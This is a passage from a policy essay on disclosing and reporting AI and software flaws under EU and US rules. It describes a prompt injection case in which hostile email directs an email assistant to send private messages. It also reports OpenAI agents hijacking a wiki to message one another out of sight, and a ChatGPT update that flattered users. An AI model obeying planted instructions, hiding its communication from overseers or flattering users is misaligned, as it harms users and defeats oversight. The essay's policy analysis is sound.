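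Its bigger weakness is that it leaves out small providers and Chinese developers, and a law firm that deploys an assistant learns nothing from it directly. The Forum wants to add other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments. It keeps the scope narrow, arguing that broad sharing would give participants too much material they can't use. Although that is a fair reason to limit the subjects covered, it is a poor reason to keep companies from hearing about a jailbreak that works on their models.

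The planned American exchange would be broader. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director's office. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. In March, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the centre as a plan and noted that the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under a 2015 information-sharing law.

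In July 2026 the White House launched a different body, Gold Eagle. It brings AI developers together with essential services, such as hospitals and banks, to share vulnerabilities that AI systems have found in software, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Jailbreaks don't obviously fit that purpose. Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but mostly doesn't order them, and at its launch the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day or explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

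Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much from the clearinghouse, though they expected it to give some help deciding what to patch first. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that by November the White House also had an AI task force, and that CISA was missing from public discussions of it. For now, an American researcher with a transferable AI flaw is probably better off going to CERT/CC than waiting for the clearinghouse or the task force.

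### When to publish

A 90-day deadline starts when the researcher sends the report. In the email case that is 3 March, so the researcher would publish on 1 June whether or not the provider had fixed the flaw. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero, the Google team that made this deadline standard, generally waits another 30 days before releasing technical details so that users can install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team shortens the deadline to seven days. Since 2025 it has also announced which product is affected about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

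A deadline for removing the flaw makes little sense when nobody knows how to remove it. The provider and the researcher can instead agree on a date for the provider to deliver specific things, such as a filter, the attack's success rate measured before and after the change, and instructions for customers. They can also publish in stages. The first notice would describe the effect and the settings that reduce the risk. Technical details could follow, and the exact text of the attack might go only to companies that need it for testing.

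Whether to warn customers before a fix exists depends on what attackers already know and on how many customers would act. Suppose attackers have a chance q of finding the flaw on their own before the fix is ready. A warning would reveal the flaw to all attackers, but a share s of customers would protect themselves in time. If H is the harm when attackers know about the flaw and no customers are protected, the expected harm is q × H without a warning and (1 − s) × H with one. The warning is better when s is greater than 1 − q.

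If q is 30%, more than 70% of customers have to act for the warning to be worthwhile. If attackers are already using the flaw, q is 1 and the warning helps as long as anyone acts. Fewer customers have to act if the notice tells them what to switch off without giving away the attack. The law firm should have heard about the problem soon after the first attack on 20 March, because it could have turned off automatic sending in minutes and the attacker already knew everything the notice would have revealed.

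AI tools probably raise q, since they make flaws easier to find. For flaws that each customer has to patch, s can be low. In ENISA's survey, 45% of IT service providers took over three months to patch critical systems. Their delays also expose the customers whose systems they run. Zorz writes that a working attack can follow the announcement of a flaw within days, or even minutes. Some organisations may let software install patches without waiting for approval, but a bad update can take down the system it was meant to protect.

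### The PHP leak

The two PHP flaws of October 2026 show what happens when details come out before the agreed date. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a web server. The first signs of one had appeared in 2024, but the fix stalled because every version of it risked breaking something and nobody knew of a workable attack. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same root cause, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. All three had good AI tools or expert staff and were looking hard at PHP, but an attacker might have the same resources and be looking just as hard.

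Publication was due on 22 October, 72 days after the first reports and well within the usual 90. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies wanted the patches and the announcement to come out together because AI models can produce an attack so quickly once a flaw is known. The plan held until two days before the date:

- **20 October:** Rumours and the flaws' CVE numbers spread online, and a security company confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original.
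- **Early on 21 October:** Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, shipped it to its own users. Attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited.
- **21 October, 14:00 UTC:** The PHP project released the patches, a day earlier than planned.

An embargo doesn't bind people who don't know about it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, one of the people involved was apparently a forum user who said they hadn't known about any restrictions.

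Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release by citing reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. ericlbarnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports. The evidence is mixed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak, but an attempt doesn't show that the attacker had a working method. The PHP Foundation found no working attack in the code circulating on the evening of 20 October. Even if the reports were right, a coordinator could have moved the release date forward for everyone. Chainguard instead protected its own users at some risk to the rest.

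The leak warned defenders, and operators took hundreds of websites offline. But Daubois (2026) writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the rumours were right about the severity and mostly wrong about how to reduce the risk. The most commonly recommended setting helped with only one of the two flaws, and none of the accounts Daubois read included the official advisory's first temporary measure for the other. An official notice on 20 October that included this measure would have been more useful than the rumours, though it would also have told attackers more.

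Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that by 30 October defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. An undated summary by the threat tracker OffSeq lists confirmed attacks, including some on network devices made by Palo Alto Networks.

Microsoft kept the Copilot flaw secret for at least 131 days, while the PHP flaw leaked after 70. Luck may explain some of the difference, but far more organisations had to know about the PHP flaw in advance. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, five recipients will all keep it 90% of the time, but forty will do so only 45% of the time. A transferable AI flaw is similar to the PHP flaw because a dozen providers and many deployers may need to prepare. A coordinator can reduce the risk by telling providers first, and deployers only once there is something for them to do. It should also have a notice with tested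 protective steps ready in case the flaw leaks.

### When delay is justified

The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" leaves some room for judgement. Freshfields' *No new duties, higher expectations* (2026), a law firm's account of the European Commission's July guidance, describes a balancing test for a vulnerability that a manufacturer discovers shortly before releasing a product. The manufacturer weighs how severe the flaw is, how easily someone could exploit it and how much harm it could do against any genuine reason for a short delay, such as fixing other vulnerabilities in a slightly later release or not taking a critical system offline unnecessarily. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons by themselves.

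ENISA's guidance for manufacturers applies similar reasoning after release. They may fix a flaw now, reduce the risk, accept the risk for a defined period or postpone the fix, provided they record why, name a person responsible and set a date to review the decision. Neither document is binding.

If the email provider had already switched off automatic sending, it could probably justify waiting two weeks to combine a filter with other security changes. It couldn't justify leaving automatic sending on because customers like it or because the filter costs too much to run. The PHP team's hesitation in 2024 is harder to judge. The risk of breaking other software was a good reason to wait while nobody knew of an attack, but the work stalled and restarted for months, in what the PHP Foundation calls a "structural failure". With a review date, the team might have made a decision before August 2026.

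The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, give companies another reason to document such decisions. Freshfields explains that a manufacturer that can still update a product generally remains responsible for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update. An injured customer's lawyer may then ask why the company waited.

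## Notifying the authorities on time

Once an attacker has used a flaw, the provider must tell the authorities quickly, even if it may have good reasons to take longer over a fix. The Cyber Resilience Act gives the provider 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send more detail, both counted from when it learns of the attack. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. AI laws mostly allow days instead of hours. A single leak can require reports under several laws, with deadlines that start at different times for different companies.

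### When the 24 hours start

Suppose the law firm installed the email assistant as a browser extension, so the Act covers it. The private messages leak on Friday 2 April. The firm notices over the weekend and calls the provider early on Monday 5 April. At 09:00 an engineer finds the attacker's instructions in the logs, followed by the messages the assistant sent in response. The provider is now aware of an actively exploited vulnerability, so the 24-hour period begins. The provider has known about the flaw since the researcher wrote on 3 March, but the period starts only when it learns that someone has exploited the flaw.

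Under the European Commission's March 2026 draft guidance, a company is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. The Commission aligned this test with EU rules on data breaches and network security, so a company can apply the same test under all three sets of rules. The Commission tells companies to assess a suspicious event immediately, whether they heard of it from a customer, an authority or the press. It sets no time limit for the assessment, because some attacks take longer to confirm than others.

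A company that wants more time could abuse this by assessing slowly. But if the law firm had left a message on Saturday that nobody at the provider heard until Monday, a regulator could reasonably argue that the provider should have done the assessment on Saturday.

The difficulty of reproducing AI flaws doesn't justify delay either, because the logs already show that the attack worked once against a real customer. Reproducing it matters more if the provider doesn't keep customers' messages, a policy many privacy-minded customers would prefer, because the provider would then need a copy of the malicious email from the firm before it could be reasonably certain.

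### Choosing a national team

The provider sends its report to one national CSIRT, which passes it to the others. Under Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the report goes to the CSIRT in the EU country where the company mostly makes decisions about the security of its products. If no EU country fits that description, it goes to the CSIRT in the country where the company has the EU office with the most employees.

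An American provider that makes its security decisions in California, with 300 employees in Dublin and 80 in Munich, would therefore report to the Irish CSIRT. A company with no EU office reports in the country of the authorised representative that handles the most of its products. If it has no representative, it uses the country of the importer that handles the most, and if it has no importer, that of the distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where it has the most users. This last rule will often apply to small AI companies that sell downloads directly, and they may not know where their users live. The Act lets them rely on the information they have and keep using the same CSIRT for later reports.

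A company that notifies the wrong country can lose part of the 24 hours. According to the October 2026 edition of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notification may be invalidated, and the company then has to resubmit it to the right team. A group with several subsidiaries must also make sure that exactly one of them reports. Both matters are easier to settle before an attack than during one.

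### What each report contains

The Act sets the deadlines and the general contents. The August edition of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* turned them into a list of fields for an online form. For the email flaw, the provider would have to supply the following:

| Report and deadline | Required contents | Email case |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning: Tuesday 6 April, 09:00 | Type of notification, manufacturer, product, a title, and the EU countries where the product is available, if known | "Exploited flaw in email assistant", sold in all 27 countries |
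| Notification: Thursday 8 April, 09:00 | General nature of the flaw and the attack, measures taken, measures users can take, and how sensitive the information is, if the company has a view | Text in incoming mail can direct the assistant; users should switch off automatic sending |
| Final report: 14 days after a fix or mitigation | Full description, severity, impact, details and date of the fix, and anything known about the attacker | The number of customers affected, how the new filter works and when it became available |

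None of the fields that describe the vulnerability is compulsory in the early warning, so a company can file it before its engineers understand what happened. This makes a 24-hour deadline realistic, but it also means the authorities can do little with the first report except ask questions and prepare.

The August list has no separate field for an attack's success rate. If an AI flaw works one time in fifty, the provider would have to put that rate in the description, along with the model version and settings. ENISA has since moved the list to a glossary, and it upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to its page on the platform, so the current form may differ.

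#### When the final report is due

If the provider releases its filter on 25 April (day 20, counting Monday 5 April as day zero), the final report is due on 9 May (day 34). Because 9 May is a Sunday, a general EU rule on time limits from 1971 probably moves the deadline to Monday 10 May. That rule doesn't extend deadlines set in hours, so the deadlines for the first two reports stay the same even at Christmas.

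This calendar assumes that no protective measure exists before day 20. The Act's 14 days start when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available. If the provider switches off automatic sending on 6 April, that arguably counts as a mitigating measure, and the final report would be due on 20 April, before the filter exists. A cautious provider would file by then and update the report later.

The alternative reading is that only a proper fix counts. A prompt injection flaw may never have a complete fix, so under this reading the final report might never be due. The Act partly addresses this problem by letting the CSIRT ask for an intermediate report at any time.

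#### Severe incidents

The steps for a severe incident are the same except for the last one. The final report is due one month after the provider submits the 72-hour notification, whether or not it has fixed anything. A provider that filed its notification on 8 April would have until 8 May.

The early warning must state whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The 72-hour notification gives an initial assessment, and ENISA's August list adds when the incident occurred and when the company detected it. The final report covers the likely root cause and the measures still under way. If an intruder reached the system a provider uses to send out model updates, the provider might still not know after a month how they got in, but it would have to report what it had found so far.

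#### Telling users

The provider must also warn users about the attack and tell them how to protect themselves. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours for this.

Under the Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer informing users may give the details only to the customers concerned, particularly if they use the product in sensitive settings where publicity could help attackers. The email provider could tell every customer on Monday to switch off automatic sending, and give the law firm the exact times and log entries it needs to work out what leaked. Neither message has to include the attacker's wording. Broader disclosure may be appropriate after the fix, for example so users can check that they are no longer affected.

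### ENISA's reporting platform

Companies file all these reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. The chosen CSIRT and ENISA normally see a report at the same time. The CSIRT then forwards the report to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available, and gives the national product regulators what they need to enforce the Act.

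The person who files needs a personal EU account with two-step login. Each manufacturer has one main representative and up to 20 others. The CSIRT checks that these people represent the company, but they can submit up to 20 notifications before it finishes. ENISA advises companies not to register until they have something to report, to spare the CSIRTs work. That advice seems risky for an AI provider with a popular app. Registration takes a few minutes once someone has an account, but the provider may need to register at night or while the person with the account is on a plane.

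Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform's first release was available only in English and that companies had to type each notification into a web form because their own software couldn't submit one. The platform also couldn't accept voluntary reports of unexploited flaws or near misses, although the Act provides for them. Anyone who wants to send one has to contact a national CSIRT directly. The near miss of 20 March, when the law firm's mail filter stopped the message, is the kind of event that voluntary reporting was meant for.

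Two smaller limitations could cause mistakes. Draft notifications are visible only to the person who wrote them, so a colleague on the next shift has to start again. The platform's countdown to the second report was also wrong in some cases, at least as of mid-October. It showed a due time 48 hours after the company submitted its early warning, instead of 72 hours after the company became aware:

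| Early warning submitted | Due time shown for the notification | Actual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13:00 | Wednesday 13:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| Tuesday 15:00 (six hours late) | Thursday 15:00 | Thursday 09:00 |

ENISA warns about the first case, in which a company sees its report marked as overdue before the deadline has passed. The last case is worse, because a company that has already missed one deadline could miss the next by trusting the display. cyberresilienceact.eu sensibly advises companies to track the time themselves and record when they started counting.

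If the reporting platform is down, companies should submit the report once the platform is working again. They can call their CSIRT in the meantime, but the call doesn't replace the report. In its answer, ENISA doesn't say whether an outage extends the deadline, so a company should keep proof that it tried to report.

ENISA doesn't appear to have published how many notifications it has received. The Act requires it to report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. Until then, outsiders may have little idea how many notifications concern AI products.

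#### When open-source stewards must report

Official documents have given different impressions of when the duty starts for open-source stewards, the organisations that support free software without selling it. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, from July 2026, describes manufacturers' duties from 11 September and then stewards' duties without a separate date, so a reader could easily conclude that both started together. The October questions and answers give 11 December 2027 as the start date for stewards.

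The stewards' duty to report starts in December 2027, because it is in Article 24, which applies with the rest of the Act. Article 14, which binds manufacturers, is one of the few parts that apply early. An organisation that maintains a free AI model under the steward rules therefore has another year before it must report an attack, while a company that sells a product containing the same model must report attacks on that product now.

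### Deadlines in AI laws

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice turns this into a number of days that depends on the type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines and contents. They appear here alongside those of the other laws:

| Law | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
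| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report |
| AI Act, Article 55 (under the code) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
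| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None specified |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | None specified |

Illinois's SB 315 will add another American report once its duty begins in 2027 or 2028.

Security laws probably have shorter deadlines because an attack may still be under way, and a CSIRT can warn other potential victims. After an accident, regulators mainly need an explanation, which takes longer to produce. The deadlines in the AI laws only partly fit this reasoning. The code allows five days to report a security breach but ten to report a death, even though a chatbot whose advice has killed one user may be giving the same advice to others.

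Under the code, a developer's first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. Later reports add the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, as well as related patterns such as near misses. These reports are far more useful for learning about AI than the Cyber Resilience Act's form. Developers may also group similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

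California requires much less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Article 73 has an unusual rule that, after an incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A provider of recruitment software that discovers a serious fault would need to inform them before retraining the model, and should keep a copy of the old version in any case.

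#### A report with no clear deadline

OpenAI's report to the European Commission in September 2026 is an early test of these rules. Researchers had found that OpenAI agents took over an unused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the case. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it, and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued something their developer didn't intend.

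A Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. It is also unclear which deadline applied. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, but the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm. The code has no obvious deadline for reporting that a model escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone.

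TNW points out another gap, because Article 55 applies to models on the market. If unreleased models are exempt, a developer might not have to report some of its most worrying incidents, since companies often test their most capable systems internally first. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for a separate break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal one it had never released. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki were also unreleased.

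### One leak, several reports

The email leak could require up to four official reports in the EU. Suppose the law firm realised on Saturday 3 April at 12:00 that personal data had leaked. The deadlines would be:

| Who reports | Law | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | GDPR | Data protection authority | Tuesday 6 April, 12:00 |
| Provider | Cyber Resilience Act | CSIRT and ENISA | Tuesday 6 April, 09:00, then Thursday 8 April, 09:00 |
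| Provider, if it is a medium-sized or larger cloud company and the incident is significant | NIS 2 | CSIRT or another national authority | Tuesday and Thursday at 09:00, then a final report after a month |
| Provider, if its model is large enough and the leak is serious | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | 10 or 20 April under the code |

The provider also has to tell the law firm about the breach without undue delay, and the firm may have to inform its clients.

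The law firm's report is due 45 hours before the provider has to explain the attack to any authority. The firm might write on Tuesday that an employee sent the messages by mistake, and the provider might write on Thursday that an attacker was responsible. The GDPR lets the firm add information later, but the two accounts would still look inconsistent. Chatzitheodorou argues in *Four clocks, one incident* that such inconsistency is a greater practical risk than missing a deadline, because authorities may judge every later filing against the first. In the article's main example, about software sold around medical devices, the data centre is often the first to know and describe what happened, but has the fewest duties under the laws on products and patient safety.

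Companies can reduce this risk by agreeing in their contracts to share a timeline as soon as either suspects an attack, and by separating what they have confirmed from what they suspect. A first report that lists the cause as unknown is easier to defend than one that presents a wrong cause as fact.

To simplify filing, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. ENISA would run the entry point, which would build on the new platform. A company would enter its information once, and the system would send it to each authority concerned. The proposal covers reports under the GDPR, NIS 2 and EU laws on financial firms, digital identity and critical organisations. It would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require reports to the authority only for breaches that pose a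 high risk to people.

The proposed single reporting system would save typing, but the laws would still have different tests and deadlines. The proposal also leaves out serious incidents under the AI Act, so a large AI provider would still need to report those separately to the AI Office. A single system would also be a more attractive target for attackers than several separate ones.

### Should governments hear about unfixed flaws?

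In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the reporting rule in the draft Cyber Resilience Act. They included people from Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The draft already limited the duty to exploited vulnerabilities, but it gave companies 24 hours to report them, usually before a fix existed. The experts had three main objections:

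- Dozens of government bodies would have access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which criminals or foreign spies could steal.
- Governments could use the flaws themselves, for intelligence or surveillance.
- Early reports would interfere with the work of researchers and companies on a fix, and might discourage people from reporting flaws at all.

They asked the EU to drop the rule or change it. Under their proposed changes, companies would report a vulnerability within 72 hours of a fix or other effective protection becoming public, agencies couldn't use the reports for spying or attacks, and good-faith research wouldn't count as exploitation.

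#### China's rule

The main evidence about what can happen when companies have to report unfixed flaws comes from China. Its 2021 rules give makers of network products 48 hours to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, even if nobody has exploited it. The report must include the affected versions, technical details and possible damage. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

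In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these vulnerability reports with China's national emergency response team. They also found that the team's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. In its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022, Microsoft found that hacking groups based in China had used more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rule took effect, and judged that the rule was a likely reason.

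Neither source proves that Chinese intelligence has used a flaw from a mandatory report. Cary and Del Rosso show that it has a route to the information, but not what it does with that information. Microsoft's argument rests on timing. Attackers of many kinds used unusually many unknown flaws in 2021, and security companies were getting better at detecting them, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Microsoft also counts only attacks that it noticed and could attribute. Clearer evidence may never appear, because a spy agency is unlikely to reveal where it learned of a flaw. Still, the two findings together make misuse likely enough that other countries should design their rules assuming it can happen.

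The Chinese government seems to want these reports early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told its maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

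Democratic governments also keep software flaws secret for their own use. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a weakness in Windows for years before telling Microsoft. Its attack tool leaked in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack in May, which disrupted British hospitals. The agency didn't learn of this flaw through a mandatory report, but the case supports two of the experts' worries, since a government kept a dangerous flaw secret and then lost control of it.

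#### How the EU limited the risk

The final Act keeps the 24-hour deadline but addresses some of these objections. The duty covers only flaws that attackers have used, not those that researchers demonstrate in good faith, so the authorities don't get a list of everything companies have found. The first two reports are general, and the company doesn't have to send a working attack.

A CSIRT can also delay passing a report on to other countries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. The risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and ordinary limits on who may see the report must be insufficient. At least one of four further conditions must also apply:

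- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack.
- The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the other countries to protect themselves.
- The CSIRT learned of the flaw while acting as a trusted go-between in a coordinated disclosure.

The CSIRT can also withhold a report from a country's team if an attacker has broken into the team's systems or if there is good reason to think the team can't keep secrets. If an attacker has compromised the platform, the CSIRT can stop using it to share reports.

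The second condition may matter more for AI than for other software. Attacking a conventional program usually takes skilled work, even with a general description of the flaw. An attack on an AI assistant can be a few sentences of plain English, so a careless description of the flaw could be close to a working attack. But the delay ends once effective protection exists, and advice to users can count as effective protection. Once the email provider has told customers to switch off automatic sending, the CSIRT may have to share the report even though the model still has the flaw.

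ENISA normally sees everything, even during a delay. Under the Act, a manufacturer can limit ENISA's access to the 72-hour notification in "particularly exceptional circumstances", so that ENISA sees only general information about the product and the attack. The manufacturer must indicate that attackers have used the flaw only in the first CSIRT's country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA can still recommend full sharing if it sees a danger to the whole EU market.

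As with the PHP embargo, each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A report on a product sold throughout the EU can go to up to 28 recipients (27 national teams and ENISA). If each recipient had a one in a thousand chance of leaking a report, 100 reports would have a 94% chance of producing at least one leak. Many such leaks would do little damage because the reports are vague, but a single leaked report with enough detail could do serious damage.

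The experts' alternative would have avoided most of this risk, but warnings would have come later. In the email case, companies would report by 28 April if the filter of 25 April were the first effective protection. The Act requires the first warning on 6 April, which gives CSIRTs 22 more days to alert other firms that use the assistant. Effective protection could take much longer for an AI flaw that no one knows how to fix. The EU's timing therefore seems better for AI products, as long as the early reports stay general. The experts also wanted to ban governments from using the reports for spying or attacks. This wouldn't have delayed any warning, but the Act's articles on reporting contain no such ban.

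## What reports teach about AI systems in use

A report about an AI flaw can feed three feedback loops: inside the provider, between companies and at an authority. The number of reports is a poor measure of whether a loop works, because reports can rise while harm falls.

### Inside the provider

A complete loop inside a provider has five steps. Someone reports a flaw, engineers find the cause, fix the flaw, and add a permanent test that later versions must pass, and then the company changes how it trains or releases models. After the email case, the last step might be to bar new assistants from sending mail unattended until they pass a test with hostile emails.

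In one well-known case, outsiders started this process after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that users posted examples online, including some in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it had no release test for flattery, and promised to add one and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

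This loop worked partly because the problem was easy to share. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts roughly indicated how many people had noticed the same thing. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve long conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to no comparable response at first. OpenAI acknowledged only in August that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion. This second problem was also harder to fix, because restoring an earlier version of the model wouldn't have removed it.

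*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case. Canvas Medical makes an AI scribe, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Over three months the company analysed 107 pieces of feedback from clinicians. Eight were about statements attributed to the wrong person, such as a father's psychiatric problems recorded as the patient's. Engineers traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to a speech recognition service better at telling speakers apart. These complaints then fell sharply.

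Canvas tests new versions on 823 cases before release. Clinicians spent 919 hours building the test, but running it costs about $3,600 per version. The share of feedback reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the company's fixes.

The test scores suggest that newer models also contributed to the improvement. The median score stayed at 83–84% through the first four versions, despite new instructions and a new structure, then rose to about 95% when Canvas adopted newer models from its suppliers. The fixes may still have helped with problems that the test doesn't measure, such as confusing buttons. But the study is by the product's maker, and 107 comments are too few to separate the effects of the fixes from those of the newer models.

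Providers probably skip the permanent test more often than any other step. They can close a report once the flaw is fixed, and adding a test takes extra work that helps only if the flaw returns. Dai and colleagues observe that bug bounties usually aim to resolve individual reports rather than look for patterns. Nobody appears to have counted how many fixed AI flaws providers add to their release tests.

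### Between companies

When one company receives a report, others can look for the same pattern and adopt a common defence. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, found that outsiders could recover part of a commercial language model's weights by sending it queries. The team told every provider it knew to be vulnerable, and several others that might be vulnerable to a variant of the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their programming interfaces in response.

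In that case the researchers forwarded the reports. Longpre and colleagues found that companies rarely pass on the reports they receive, so the feedback usually stops if no one else forwards them.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement could repair this link for its members. It allows them to use shared information to build safety tests and generate training examples that address known gaps, so a jailbreak reported to one member could end up in another's release checks.

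The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. The Cyber Resilience Act could have this effect. If one provider tells another that attackers are exploiting the other's product, the warning could start the recipient's 24-hour reporting deadline. This gives the recipient a reason to avoid such warnings, even though receiving them makes its customers safer.

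*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that a coordination centre tag each report and send it to organisations that subscribe to the tag. Meta might subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. This would solve the problem of finding out whom to tell.

### At the authority

An authority that hears from many companies may notice a trend that none of them can see alone. For example, the US road safety agency began investigating Tesla's driver assistance software, Autopilot, in 2021 after a series of crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update intended to keep drivers attentive. The agency opened another inquiry four months later, partly because cars with the update had also crashed. Without that follow-up, the agency would not have known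 whether the update was enough.

Reports can also change the rules. The FairFare project collected pay data from rideshare drivers, whose pay depends on a company's algorithm. Dai and colleagues write that the resulting statistics directly affected legislation. One driver's complaint about low pay is much easier to dismiss than figures from many drivers.

An authority that receives reports is most likely to fail at analyzing them. Dai and colleagues compare two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must answer them. Dai and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that came from looking at the complaints collectively, although the bureau says it uses complaints in its supervision. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, exists to find side effects that appear unusually often. Its staff look for patterns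 from the start and have discovered several side effects this way.

AI authorities have few staff to analyze reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon's investment in a single AI developer, Anthropic, was $4 billion. The comparison is loose because an investment isn't a safety budget, but an institute of that size couldn't examine thousands of reports closely. In the EU, ENISA's first report on trends is due in 2028, and several generations of models may be released and replaced before then.

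### Why reports can rise while harm falls

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = harmful events × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

Suppose an AI product causes 10,000 harmful events a year. People notice one in ten and report one in ten of those, so the provider receives 100 reports. The provider then fixes a flaw, which halves the number of events, and introduces an easier reporting form, which triples the share of noticed events that people report.

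| | Events | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| After | 5,000 | 10% | 30% | 150 |

Reports can rise by 50% even when a product does half as much harm as before. If the provider hides its reporting form, reports will fall even if the product gets worse. A law that compared providers by their number of reports would therefore reward the ones that are hardest to contact.

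Reporting rates for AI systems in use can be very low. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI scribe at a large US hospital system. Doctors wrote comments about 467 of 50,123 consultations, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 wrote none, while one wrote 151, almost a third of the total. Sleep medicine was one of the largest groups of complaints, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. The scribe may therefore have been no worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties.

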